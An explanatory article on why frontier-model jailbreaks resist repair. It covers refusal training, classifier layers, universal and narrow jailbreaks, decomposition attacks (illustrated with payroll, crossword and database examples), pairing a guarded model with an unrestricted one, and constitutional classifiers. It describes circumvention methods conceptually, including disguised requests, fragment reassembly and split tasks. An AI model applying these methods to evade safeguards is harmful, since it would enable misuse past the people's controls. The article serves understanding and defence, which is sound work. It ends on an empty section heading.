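# Why jailbreaks of frontier AI models are hard to fix: split tasks, refusal filters and the cost of misuse

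## How AI companies try to stop models from giving dangerous help

Frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, can answer questions and carry out tasks on almost any subject. On a few subjects, that help could contribute to serious harm, so the companies that run the models try to withhold it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards that the AI developers in the forum use or study. Two of its main concerns are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and help with major cyberattacks.

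Developers filter some dangerous material out of the text they train models on so that the models never learn it. But much technical knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. The biology that lets a model assist with vaccine research could also help someone alter a pathogen. A model may also piece together the removed knowledge from harmless material left in the training text. Developers therefore leave most dual-use knowledge in place and try to control what the model does with it.

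As a harmless example, suppose a newspaper runs a chatbot that helps readers with crosswords, and the editors don't want it to reveal the answers to the current prize puzzle. The bot can solve the puzzle. Its general advice is dual use in a small way, since explaining how anagram clues work helps honest solvers and cheats equally.

### Refusal training

Developers first train a model to predict text, which gives it broad abilities but does not make it reliably decline any requests. They then shape how it responds to people in a second stage called post-training. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests.

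The Frontier Model Forum describes several methods, which developers usually combine. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of good behaviour, including refusals, and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In a newer variant, another AI system does much of the judging by comparing the answers with a written set of principles.

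The newspaper's editors might collect a few thousand requests for prize answers, each paired with a polite refusal, and a few thousand questions about old puzzles, each paired with a full reply. Training would then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its replies followed the same pattern. This process doesn't install a rule that the bot must obey. Some companies write down their policies and train the model to reason about them before it answers, but a written policy still affects the answers through what the model has learned.

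Companies measure refusal as a rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra, released that September, a score of 0.998 for safe responses to the most severe biology requests and 0.970 for dual-use ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.943 and 0.911. Astra did slightly worse at avoiding needless refusals of harmless biology questions, scoring 0.978 to Sol's 0.989. In a tougher test reported in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts and Sol refused 59%. These are difficult test prompts, so the figures do not describe ordinary traffic. They do show that refusal can become much more reliable between two models of the same year, though the newer model still sometimes fails to refuse.

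Some failures remain because a model learns the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse from a finite number of examples, so the boundary is only approximate. Ben Hayum explains in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the think tank CNAS, that better data can sharpen this boundary, but no model generalises perfectly to requests it has not seen in training.

Learned refusals can also be surprisingly shallow. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues showed that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer (tokens are the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time). When they made a model without safety training more likely to open with a refusal, it looked about as safe as one that had been trained for safety. This apparent safety collapsed once an answer started in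 some other way. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that this happens because each token continues the text before it, so training can produce a whole refusal by changing little more than its opening.

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a network that produce safety behaviour. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which one team traced this behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, which are small components of the network, and another attributed over 90% of the causal effect on safety to about 5% of neurons. Models can also represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a model could recognise the harm and still answer. It is unclear how far these results apply to the newest commercial models, whose developers have since changed their training methods.

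### The path of one request

Because refusal training sometimes fails, companies put other safeguards around the model, an approach they call defence in depth. Anthropic's July 2026 account of the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model listed access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. A safety classifier flags or blocks dangerous requests and answers, using either a separate system or a reading of the model's internal activity. OpenAI has published a fuller description of a similar arrangement for Astra.

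The first safeguard depends on the user's account. OpenAI applies stricter refusal rules to accounts it considers higher risk and gives vetted security and biology professionals more latitude. In one of its tests, the model has to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates that a security flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of those tasks under standard access and 92% under the access programme for approved defenders.

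Next, a fast classifier checks the topic of the conversation. OpenAI's checks only whether the content touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. The newspaper's would check whether the message concerns the prize puzzle, which this one does. A flag at this stage sends the conversation on for closer examination without blocking anything.

The model now writes its reply or refuses. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. If their pattern suggests harmful content is coming, the service pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to continue.

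A slower monitor, which OpenAI has trained to reason about safety, examines the reply. It decides which category on a list of threats the reply fits, if any, and blocks high-risk replies. It would let through an explanation of the clue's wordplay but block the answer. Companies differ in what they do after a block. When Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* appeared in June 2026, Fable 5 users whose request set off a classifier received a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

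Some checks happen after the conversation has ended. If an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may escalate it to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and can then restrict or ban it. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, a change that had real downsides with customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases better than software can, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations. At the newspaper, a reader who asked about thirty clues from the same prize puzzle in one evening might attract attention, even if no single question would.

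The layers protect better together when they fail on different requests. If two safeguards each miss 5% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25%. If they tend to miss the same requests, the figure could be as high as 5%. For this reason, OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers.

### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak defeats these safeguards, wholly or in part. The crossword bot can illustrate the main terms:

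| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A way of using a model that gets help its safeguards should have withheld | A reader gets the bot to reveal a prize answer |
| Narrow jailbreak | A jailbreak that works only in particular cases | The method reveals 14 across and fails on every other clue |
| Universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that works across most requests in a dangerous field | The same method reveals nearly every prize answer |
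| Attack success rate | The share of attempted harmful tasks that the attacker completes | A tester tries for 20 prize answers and gets 5, a rate of 25% |
| False positive rate | The share of legitimate requests that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks | The bot refuses 3 of 100 questions about last year's puzzles, a rate of 3% |

Universal jailbreaks were once easy to find. The best known from ChatGPT's early days, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, was a passage of text that users could add to almost any forbidden question. It dates from around 2023, when refusal training was often the only obstacle. Developers have since added classifiers and paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and a harmful request to a well-defended service now has to get past several systems.

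Some AI services are less well defended than others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four companies' flagship models in July 2026 with 1,000 random combinations of widely accessible techniques. It found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two models may still have universal jailbreaks, because the study left out the more powerful methods that adapt to a model's responses. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in June that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find universal ones in time.

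The word "universal" also has no fixed definition. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when its attack success rate exceeds 75% in at least one dangerous field. CNAS uses the word for text that works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated fields. A company could therefore truthfully report no universal jailbreaks under one definition even if its model has several under another.

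Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It classes a jailbreak as minor if the jailbreak gets answers only to requests inside that margin. This is one reason why a report that someone has jailbroken a model is, on its own, weak evidence of danger.

Attack success rates need similar care, because they depend on how many attempts the tester allows. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. When OpenAI tests a model against attackers that adapt over several turns, it counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt within the budget.

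OpenAI defines a jailbreak as an adversarial prompt that gets around refusal training. The wider definition in the table also covers cases with no strange wording, such as when a person gets a forbidden result through a series of ordinary-looking requests.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to repair than a software bug

A jailbroken model produces unwanted answers with the same parameters that produce its useful ones, so a developer can seldom fix a jailbreak by correcting a faulty line, as a programmer usually can with an ordinary software bug. Developers can train the model further, adjust its internal activity or put another classifier in front of it. Each of these also changes how the system treats similar requests, and nobody can list all of those requests to test the fix.

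If the crossword editors trained the bot to refuse one phrasing of a request for the prize puzzle's answer, a different phrasing might work, because the answer would still be in the model. Training it to refuse any mention of the prize puzzle would also stop it from telling readers when the next one comes out.

In June 2026, Anthropic had to decide how to respond after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new classifier anyway. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it does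 not show how well the classifier would block others. In September, Anthropic said the safeguards on the successor model, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of side effect. The researchers collected 400 cases in which one of eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) had given harmful help. For each case, they generated 29 similar requests. Nineteen kept the harmful purpose but changed the form, for example through paraphrase or translation, and ten were harmless requests with a similar structure or vocabulary. A good repair should make the model refuse the original request and the nineteen variants while still answering the ten harmless ones.

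The team tried four repair methods that alter a model's internal activity. Some methods that worked against the harmful variants also made the model refuse many similar but harmless requests. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge barely fell, so a developer who relied on such a test could have judged the repair a success. The experiments used mostly small models and only one family of repairs, and a company with its own classifiers and far more data may do better.

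Repairs to public jailbreaks can fail in the opposite way, by being too narrow. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of widely shared prompts to work poorly because companies patch them, but found that the mechanisms behind those prompts could also work in new ones.

Reporting and fixing jailbreaks is still useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak, and that the weak point is the lack of a safe and reliable way for researchers to tell them. Some practices from software security seem to transfer to AI. Two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, support programmes that reward people who report ways around safeguards (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard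 Bypass Threats*). Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, comparable to the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws.

Astra's pre-release testing suggests what repeated repair can achieve. OpenAI retried the cyber jailbreaks reported against earlier models, and none produced a qualifying exploit on its benchmark. It also searched for new techniques and found further jailbreaks that drew out help with exploit development, so it added mitigations for those too. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

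## What splitting a task into subtasks means

When an AI service would refuse a request, a person can sometimes still get the result by asking for its parts separately and combining the answers. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. The separate requests can be worded normally, and the service may answer each of them for other people every day, since the harm comes from combining the answers.

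### One salary from two totals

Suppose a company's payroll system gives total salaries for groups of five or more staff, so that managers can plan budgets, but never gives one person's salary. Maria works in a department of ten. A colleague asks for her salary, and the system refuses.

The colleague then asks for the total pay of all ten people, which is 520,000, and the total pay of the nine people other than Maria, which is 470,000. Subtraction gives Maria's salary:

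520,000 − 470,000 = 50,000

Both answers followed the rule, since the groups had ten and nine members. The ten-person total is compatible with almost any salary for Maria, and the nine-person total doesn't include her. Anyone checking the system's log line by line would find no mistake. The colleague subtracted one total from the other on paper, outside the system's control.

### The conditions for a decomposition attack

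Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, give a definition that is precise enough to test. It comes down to four conditions:

- The service refuses the whole task when someone asks for it directly.
- The attacker cannot complete the task without the service.
- The attacker can divide the task into two or more requests, each of which the service should allow if it judges that request alone.
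- No single answer is enough to complete the task, but the answers together are.

The payroll case meets all four conditions. Each condition excludes cases that aren't split tasks. If the attacker could do the task alone, the service's help would not be essential. If one part deserved refusal on its own, a good filter could stop the attack at that part. If one answer were enough, the request for it would be a reworded request for the whole task.

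The word "should" in the condition about separate requests excludes ordinary filtering errors, in which a filter allows a dangerous request and better training might correct the mistake. In a decomposition attack, even a filter that judged each request perfectly on its own would still let every part through.

Sun and colleagues used these conditions to screen 491 synthetic programming tasks, which they ran only in a sealed test environment. Two commercial models had to refuse the whole task. A smaller model, which the team had modified so that it would not refuse, had to fail at the task alone and then write a plan with one request for each part. All 491 tasks led to a refusal and a well-formed plan, but only 262 qualified, because in the rest either the parts or the program assembled from them did not work. So it is easier to plan how to divide a task than to get parts that fit together.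 Programs are also unusually easy to check because a computer can run them, whereas a person assembling advice about laboratory work would have no such test.

### The same problem in databases

Computer scientists were studying this kind of attack in the 1970s. Denning and Schlorer call it the inference problem in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983). They introduce it with the example of a department that has only one female professor. Anyone who knows the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men can work out hers.

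*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows why tightening the rule on group size doesn't fix the problem, using an imaginary college with twelve people in its records. Their salaries total $194,000. Without the only female computer science professor, they total $179,000, so she earns $15,000. The designers could respond by refusing totals for very large groups as well as very small ones, since a total for eleven of the twelve people gives away the twelfth person's salary.

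But a questioner could instead ask for the total pay of the five women ($90,000) and of the four women who are not computer science professors ($75,000). Both groups are of a permitted size, and the difference is again $15,000. Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases allow some version of this trick. They concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without making it secure.

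How much a set of answers reveals also depends on what the questioner already knows. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, describe a database of nine political donors that gives only totals for groups of three, such as an industry or region. The available totals are enough to work out what every donor gave. Someone who already knows that the only northeastern donor outside the sugar industry gave $60,000 can work out another donor's contribution from just two totals. The sugar industry gave $120,000, the northeast gave $90,000, and the two groups have two donors in common. The remaining sugar donor therefore gave $120,000 − $90,000 + $60,000, or $90,000. The same two totals would reveal less to someone without that prior knowledge, and the database cannot detect who has it.

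Dobkin and colleagues also calculated how much limiting the overlap between groups would help. Suppose that every total covers exactly ten people and that the questioner already knows one person's salary. Two questions are enough to reveal another salary if two groups may share nine people, but at least nine are needed if they may share only one. In that case, eighteen questions are enough in a database of 83 people or more. The limit makes the attack harder, and in a small enough database it prevents the attack entirely. Denning and Schlorer nevertheless saw no practical use for such limits, because ordinary studies need overlapping groups. For example, a researcher who wants the total for all employees will usually want the totals for men and women too.

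Denning and Schlorer divide many of the possible protections into "memoryless" controls, which keep no record of earlier questions, and "audit based" ones, which do. People who work on AI safeguards similarly distinguish stateless defences, which assess each request alone, from stateful ones, which also use earlier requests. In the payroll case, a stateful defence could block the request for the nine-person total because the system had already given out the ten-person total.

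By 1983 the outlook for databases had improved. One audit method kept a full record of the sums already given out and checked whether a new one would reveal any individual's value. Designers could also add small random errors to the answers. Denning and Schlorer thought that a combination of simple measures could protect many databases well enough. But these remedies transfer poorly to AI services. An auditor can calculate exactly what a set of totals reveals, but there is no comparable way to calculate what two explanations of chemistry reveal together. Adding errors is also a problem, because a deliberately inaccurate answer to an engineering question could be dangerous, whereas a slightly inaccurate average may still be useful.

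### The mosaic idea in the handling of secrets

Intelligence agencies describe the same effect with the mosaic theory, which holds that facts with little meaning on their own can become significant when someone combines them. The lawyer David Pozen traced the theory's use in American disputes over access to government records in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005).

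Officials have disagreed about what follows from it. The US Department of Energy has a rule that nobody may divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified, so at least one part must be secret too. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on American secrecy rules that first appeared as an article in 1992, uses this principle to argue that a plain list of unclassified facts should never be classified. One of its arguments is that releasing each unclassified fact does zero damage, so the total damage from releasing the list is also zero.

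In the payroll example, neither total reveals Maria's salary, but the two together reveal it exactly. Adding up the damage from each disclosure can therefore understate the damage from both. Keeping the nine-person total secret from the start, as a defender of the Energy Department's principle might propose, would protect Maria but deny the figure to every manager with an honest need for it.

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allowed officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they revealed a connection that deserved secrecy and that the separate items did not reveal. Officials then have to decide how many items make a collection secret. *Classification of Compilations of Information* recounts a puzzle about 500 missile silos. The location of one silo is unclassified and the full list is secret, but it is unclear whether a list of 23, or of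 499, should be classified. An AI company that wanted to stop a decomposition attack partway would similarly have to decide which answer to withhold.

The mosaic theory can also justify too much secrecy. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, observes that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but people in national security disputes usually offer it as an argument. Almost any fact could reveal something sensitive when combined with others, so an official who applies the theory without limit can withhold nearly anything. A company could make the same mistake by refusing every question that might contribute to something harmful.

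In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied the name to language models, using "mosaic prompts" for requests that a user makes in separate contexts to build a forbidden result from permitted answers. In their account, the user also needs to know how to combine the answers, though the model might supply that too.

### How decomposition differs from other jailbreaks

Several other kinds of jailbreak also involve breaking up, spreading out or hiding a request. They differ from decomposition in that at least one of the answers is something the service should have withheld. The payroll system can illustrate this if we imagine that it holds conversations like a chatbot.

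| Method | What the colleague does | Answer that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised request | Asks for Maria's salary in a code that the system can read | The only answer |
| Gradual escalation | Begins with general questions about pay and moves in small steps towards Maria's | The last answer |
| Fragments joined in one prompt | Sends the forbidden question in pieces and has the system join them | The only answer |
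| Decomposition | Asks for two permitted totals and subtracts | None |

A disguised request changes only the form of the forbidden content. Glukhov and colleagues point out that an encrypted copy of a forbidden text is equally forbidden if the reader can decode it. A filter may fail to recognise the copy, which is a serious difficulty, but the answer does at least contain the forbidden content.

Gradual escalation relies on the model being more willing to take a small step than a large one. The conversation still ends in an answer the service should have withheld, so a filter that examined the last reply carefully could catch it. Decomposition can also happen within one conversation. Maria's colleague could ask for both totals in the same minute, and neither reply would break the rule.

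Attacks that join fragments inside a single prompt cause the most confusion, because researchers sometimes call this decomposition too. For example, the 2024 paper on the DrAttack jailbreak has "prompt decomposition and reconstruction" in its title. In these attacks, the attacker splits up the wording of a request and the model puts it back together, so the model receives the whole task and its answer is itself harmful. In a decomposition attack as Sun and colleagues define it, the attacker splits up the work and assembles the results elsewhere.

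Real attacks can combine these methods. Someone might split a task into five parts and disguise the one the service would otherwise refuse. That part fails the condition about separate requests, and a filter that detects the disguise could block it.

### A student and a library

Sun and colleagues treat a request as part of an attack because someone combines its answer with the answers to the other parts, not because of its text. On this view, a student who happens to ask one of the attacker's questions is an ordinary user, even if the wording is identical. They built their experiments around such users. For each part of an attack, they generated harmless requests for the same functionality and checked that the answers passed the same tests.

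A harder case is a student who asks all the questions for innocent reasons. Sun and colleagues don't cover this case, because no harmless user in their model collects all the parts. Their measure of success depends only on which answers a person or group has received, so it would count this student as having completed the task.

The database literature defines compromise in two ways. For Denning and colleagues, a compromise happens when a questioner *deduces* something confidential. For Dobkin and colleagues, it is enough that the answers determine the confidential value, whether or not anyone works it out. An accountant who requests both payroll totals for a budget and never subtracts them has compromised the database only in the second sense. It seems best to keep the two ideas separate for AI services. The innocent student now has everything needed for the harmful result, which may worry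 the company, but has not attacked anything. A company that bans such a student has misjudged the person, even if it correctly saw that the answers together give the harmful result.

A different problem arises when a chatbot gives an attacker five answers that are all in textbooks anyone can read in a library. The chatbot has helped, but the attacker could have managed without it, so the condition that the attacker needs the service seems not to be met. *Classification of Compilations of Information* makes a similar point about secrets, that there is no use in classifying a list an adversary could put together independently. The relevant measure is misuse uplift, which is what an attacker achieves with a model beyond what other available tools allow.

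Whether someone "could have used a library" is often a matter of degree. A trained chemist might find and understand the right pages in an afternoon, while a novice might need a year or give up. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues check whether one small model completes the task within a fixed budget. That makes the condition testable, but the model's failure does not show that a patient person with a search engine would also fail.

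Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) note in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that a person who can already produce a harmful text could "misuse" any model just by having it copy the text out. To exclude such cases, they require the attacker to be limited in some way. The attacker may want to automate work that a person could do by hand, or the models may be able to do things that no person can. The same set of answers can therefore give almost no uplift to someone who could find them in a library, but a good deal to someone who wants to repeat a task ten thousand times.

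### A capable model that refuses and a weaker one that does not

In the payroll example, the only step left to do outside the system is a subtraction. Many tasks require more outside work than that, and an attacker may use a second AI model to help with it. The most capable commercial models usually have the strongest safeguards. Open-weight models are often less capable, and users can remove their refusal training.

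Jones and colleagues consider an attacker who has access to several models and wants an output that fits some forbidden description. At each turn, the attacker chooses a model and gives it a prompt, taking into account everything the models have produced so far. The attacker succeeds if an output fits the description before the permitted number of turns runs out. With only one model, this is the usual case that companies test before a release.

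A second model helps an attacker when the two models have different strengths. Jones and colleagues argue that many malicious tasks combine difficult but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones. The capable model would refuse the harmful parts and the weaker one cannot do the difficult parts, but together they can complete the whole task.

Suppose a newspaper's crossword bot refuses to solve prize clues. A reader also has a small model on a laptop that will attempt any clue but is very bad at wordplay. The reader can ask the bot to explain how a certain type of clue works, with examples from old puzzles, and then have the small model apply that explanation to the prize clue. This is much easier for the small model than solving the clue unaided, and the bot never receives the clue or reveals a prize answer.

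Decomposition works on more tasks when the attacker also has a second model that does not refuse. An attacker who uses only one well-guarded service has to make every part of the task look acceptable to it. With a second model, the attacker can send an openly forbidden part there instead, and the guarded service never receives it. The small model in Sun and colleagues' experiments has a related role, planning the requests to the guarded service and assembling its answers.

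Jones and colleagues also checked whether splitting the task would have been enough without a second model. In a test on computer code, they divided the work in the same way but gave every part to a single model. Nearly all the pairings of a capable model with a weaker one succeeded far more often than either model did alone.

They describe this as misuse "without jailbreaking", because the capable model's safeguards work as intended throughout. This is accurate under OpenAI's definition of a jailbreak, which covers only adversarial prompts, but the misuse is still a jailbreak under the wider definition. A company that counts only adversarial prompts as jailbreaks could therefore report that its model passed every test and miss this kind of misuse completely.

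Testing each model separately also misses the risk from combining models. A company can measure what its own model refuses, but the combined risk also depends on which other models people can run, and that changes with every new release. Jones and colleagues used weak models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, while Sun and colleagues used a version of Qwen3.5, a later model. As weaker models improve, attackers need less help from the guarded one. If a weaker model can eventually do the whole task, no safeguard on the guarded model can prevent the harm.

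## Why a filter that sees one request cannot settle dual-use cases

A decomposition attack works because each part is a request the service should allow. Some requests are also hard to judge even without splitting, because an attacker and a defender need exactly the same help. Filters have become much better at recognising dangerous requests, even disguised ones, but the text of a request often doesn't show who is asking or why.

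### Training a filter from written rules

The best-documented filters of this kind come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters meant to stop universal jailbreaks that could help a novice produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filters are based on a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to allow and to block. The chemistry rules, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the filter refuses too many harmless requests.

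A language model without refusal training then writes questions in every category, with both harmless and harmful answers. Other software translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The team also adds ordinary harmless questions collected from contractors. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate fresh training data.

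The 2025 system used two classifiers. One read the user's message, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it and estimated, after every token, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the service stopped the answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

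The test's flaws biased its results in both directions. Many of the best scores came from long or vague answers that satisfied the marking scheme without giving much dangerous help, which made the attacks look more successful than they were. But testers earned their money once an answer had half the full detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

A later version used a smaller model and a longer list of permitted topics. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the rise was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against this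 first generation of classifiers.

### Reading the answer together with the question

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the design with separate classifiers. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking document and have the model join them up. An attacker could also get the model to answer in a kind of code that looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. Such tricks made the model less capable. Its accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 74% to 49% with one trick and 32% with another.

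The team replaced the classifier that checked only the user's message with an "exchange classifier", which checks each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This made the system harder to break but raised the cost of the safeguards by half, so the team looked for a cheap way to decide which conversations needed the new classifier.

A linear probe is a small program that checks for harmful content using the model's own activations. At each token, it computes a score *z = w · a + b*, multiplying each activation in the list *a* by a learned weight from the list *w*, then adding up the results and a constant *b*. A high score suggests harmful content. The probe takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer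 to be flagged.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate exchange classifier also checks the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. A high probe score leads only to another check, so the team could let the probe flag exchanges more readily. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal during a month-long trial on real traffic.

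The team compared the final system with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design and two intermediate versions. A "high-risk vulnerability" here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Cost of safeguards (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
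|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system is clearly cheaper to run, adding roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, according to Anthropic. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, when about four would be expected at the 2025 design's rate. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%.

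Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with both a small and a larger classifier, using automated tools and much effort. The tests also covered only questions about weapons, where few people have a good reason to ask for the forbidden details.

### The same words from different people

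In computer security, defenders ask for dangerous-sounding help every day. Suppose two people paste the same program into a chatbot and ask which parts are insecure. One maintains the program and the other wants to break into a company that uses it. A filter that checks only the text must treat both requests the same way.

More training data would not solve this. At best, the filter could learn what proportion of the people who send that text intend harm. If the proportion is one in a thousand, even a filter that estimated it exactly would leave the company to choose between blocking 999 legitimate users to stop one attacker and serving all thousand.

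Users can explain their purpose, but an attacker can write the same explanation, so a model or filter that gives weight to it helps a dishonest user as much as an honest one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the company's Claude Opus 5.

Even when harmful requests do look different from legitimate ones, their rarity makes filtering difficult. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service receives 10 million requests and 100 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

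| | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Allowed | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

Only about one flag in 106 is correct. The false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%, for half the flags to be correct. Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely change the share of flags that are correct.

The effect of these mistakes depends on what the company does with a flag. If it only sends the user to a weaker model, 10,000 mistakes among 10 million requests may be tolerable. If it bans every flagged account, it will punish users for about a hundred innocent requests for every malicious one. Human review would take about 1,700 hours at ten minutes per flag, roughly a year's work for one person.

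The mistakes also fall unevenly. If 100,000 of the 10 million requests concerned computer security and all the false positives fell among them, about one in ten legitimate security requests would set off the filter, even though the service could truthfully report an overall rate of 0.1%.

A second filter can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it checked only the requests the first had flagged, caught 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate ones. About 90 harmful and 100 legitimate requests would remain, so nearly half the flags would be correct. This works for requests that the first filter misclassified, but not for the program that both a maintainer and an attacker have pasted in, because the second filter would have the same text to work from. The second check would need information from outside the request, such as who the user is.

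### Four categories and a safety margin

Anthropic has explained in unusual detail where it draws the line for computer security. In July 2026, Anthropic listed four categories of use that the classifiers on Fable 5 try to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
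| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow it, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

Even some prohibited work has defensive uses. For example, security teams sometimes imitate attackers' methods for hiding from antivirus software, but Anthropic forbids help with this because attackers gain much more from it than defenders do. In the high-risk category, the company says the difference between legitimate and harmful work lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", neither of which a classifier can determine from a request.

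This precautionary blocking is the safety margin. A classifier gives each exchange a score, and Anthropic chooses the score at which blocking begins. If blocking began only at scores that clearly indicated harm, the classifier would miss harmful requests that scored slightly lower. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

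A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a trick that slips slightly past the threshold may reach only low-risk help.

The boundary between the two dual-use categories depends on what other models can do. A flaw that only Fable 5 can find is high-risk, but it becomes low-risk once several ordinary models can find it. (Anthropic's draft severity scale also measures jailbreaks against the tools available at the time.) When a user asks the model to look for flaws in a program, nobody yet knows how hard any flaws will be to find. The classifier can read the answer as it appears, but it would then have to judge whether another model would have found the same flaws.

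### The Fable 5 episode

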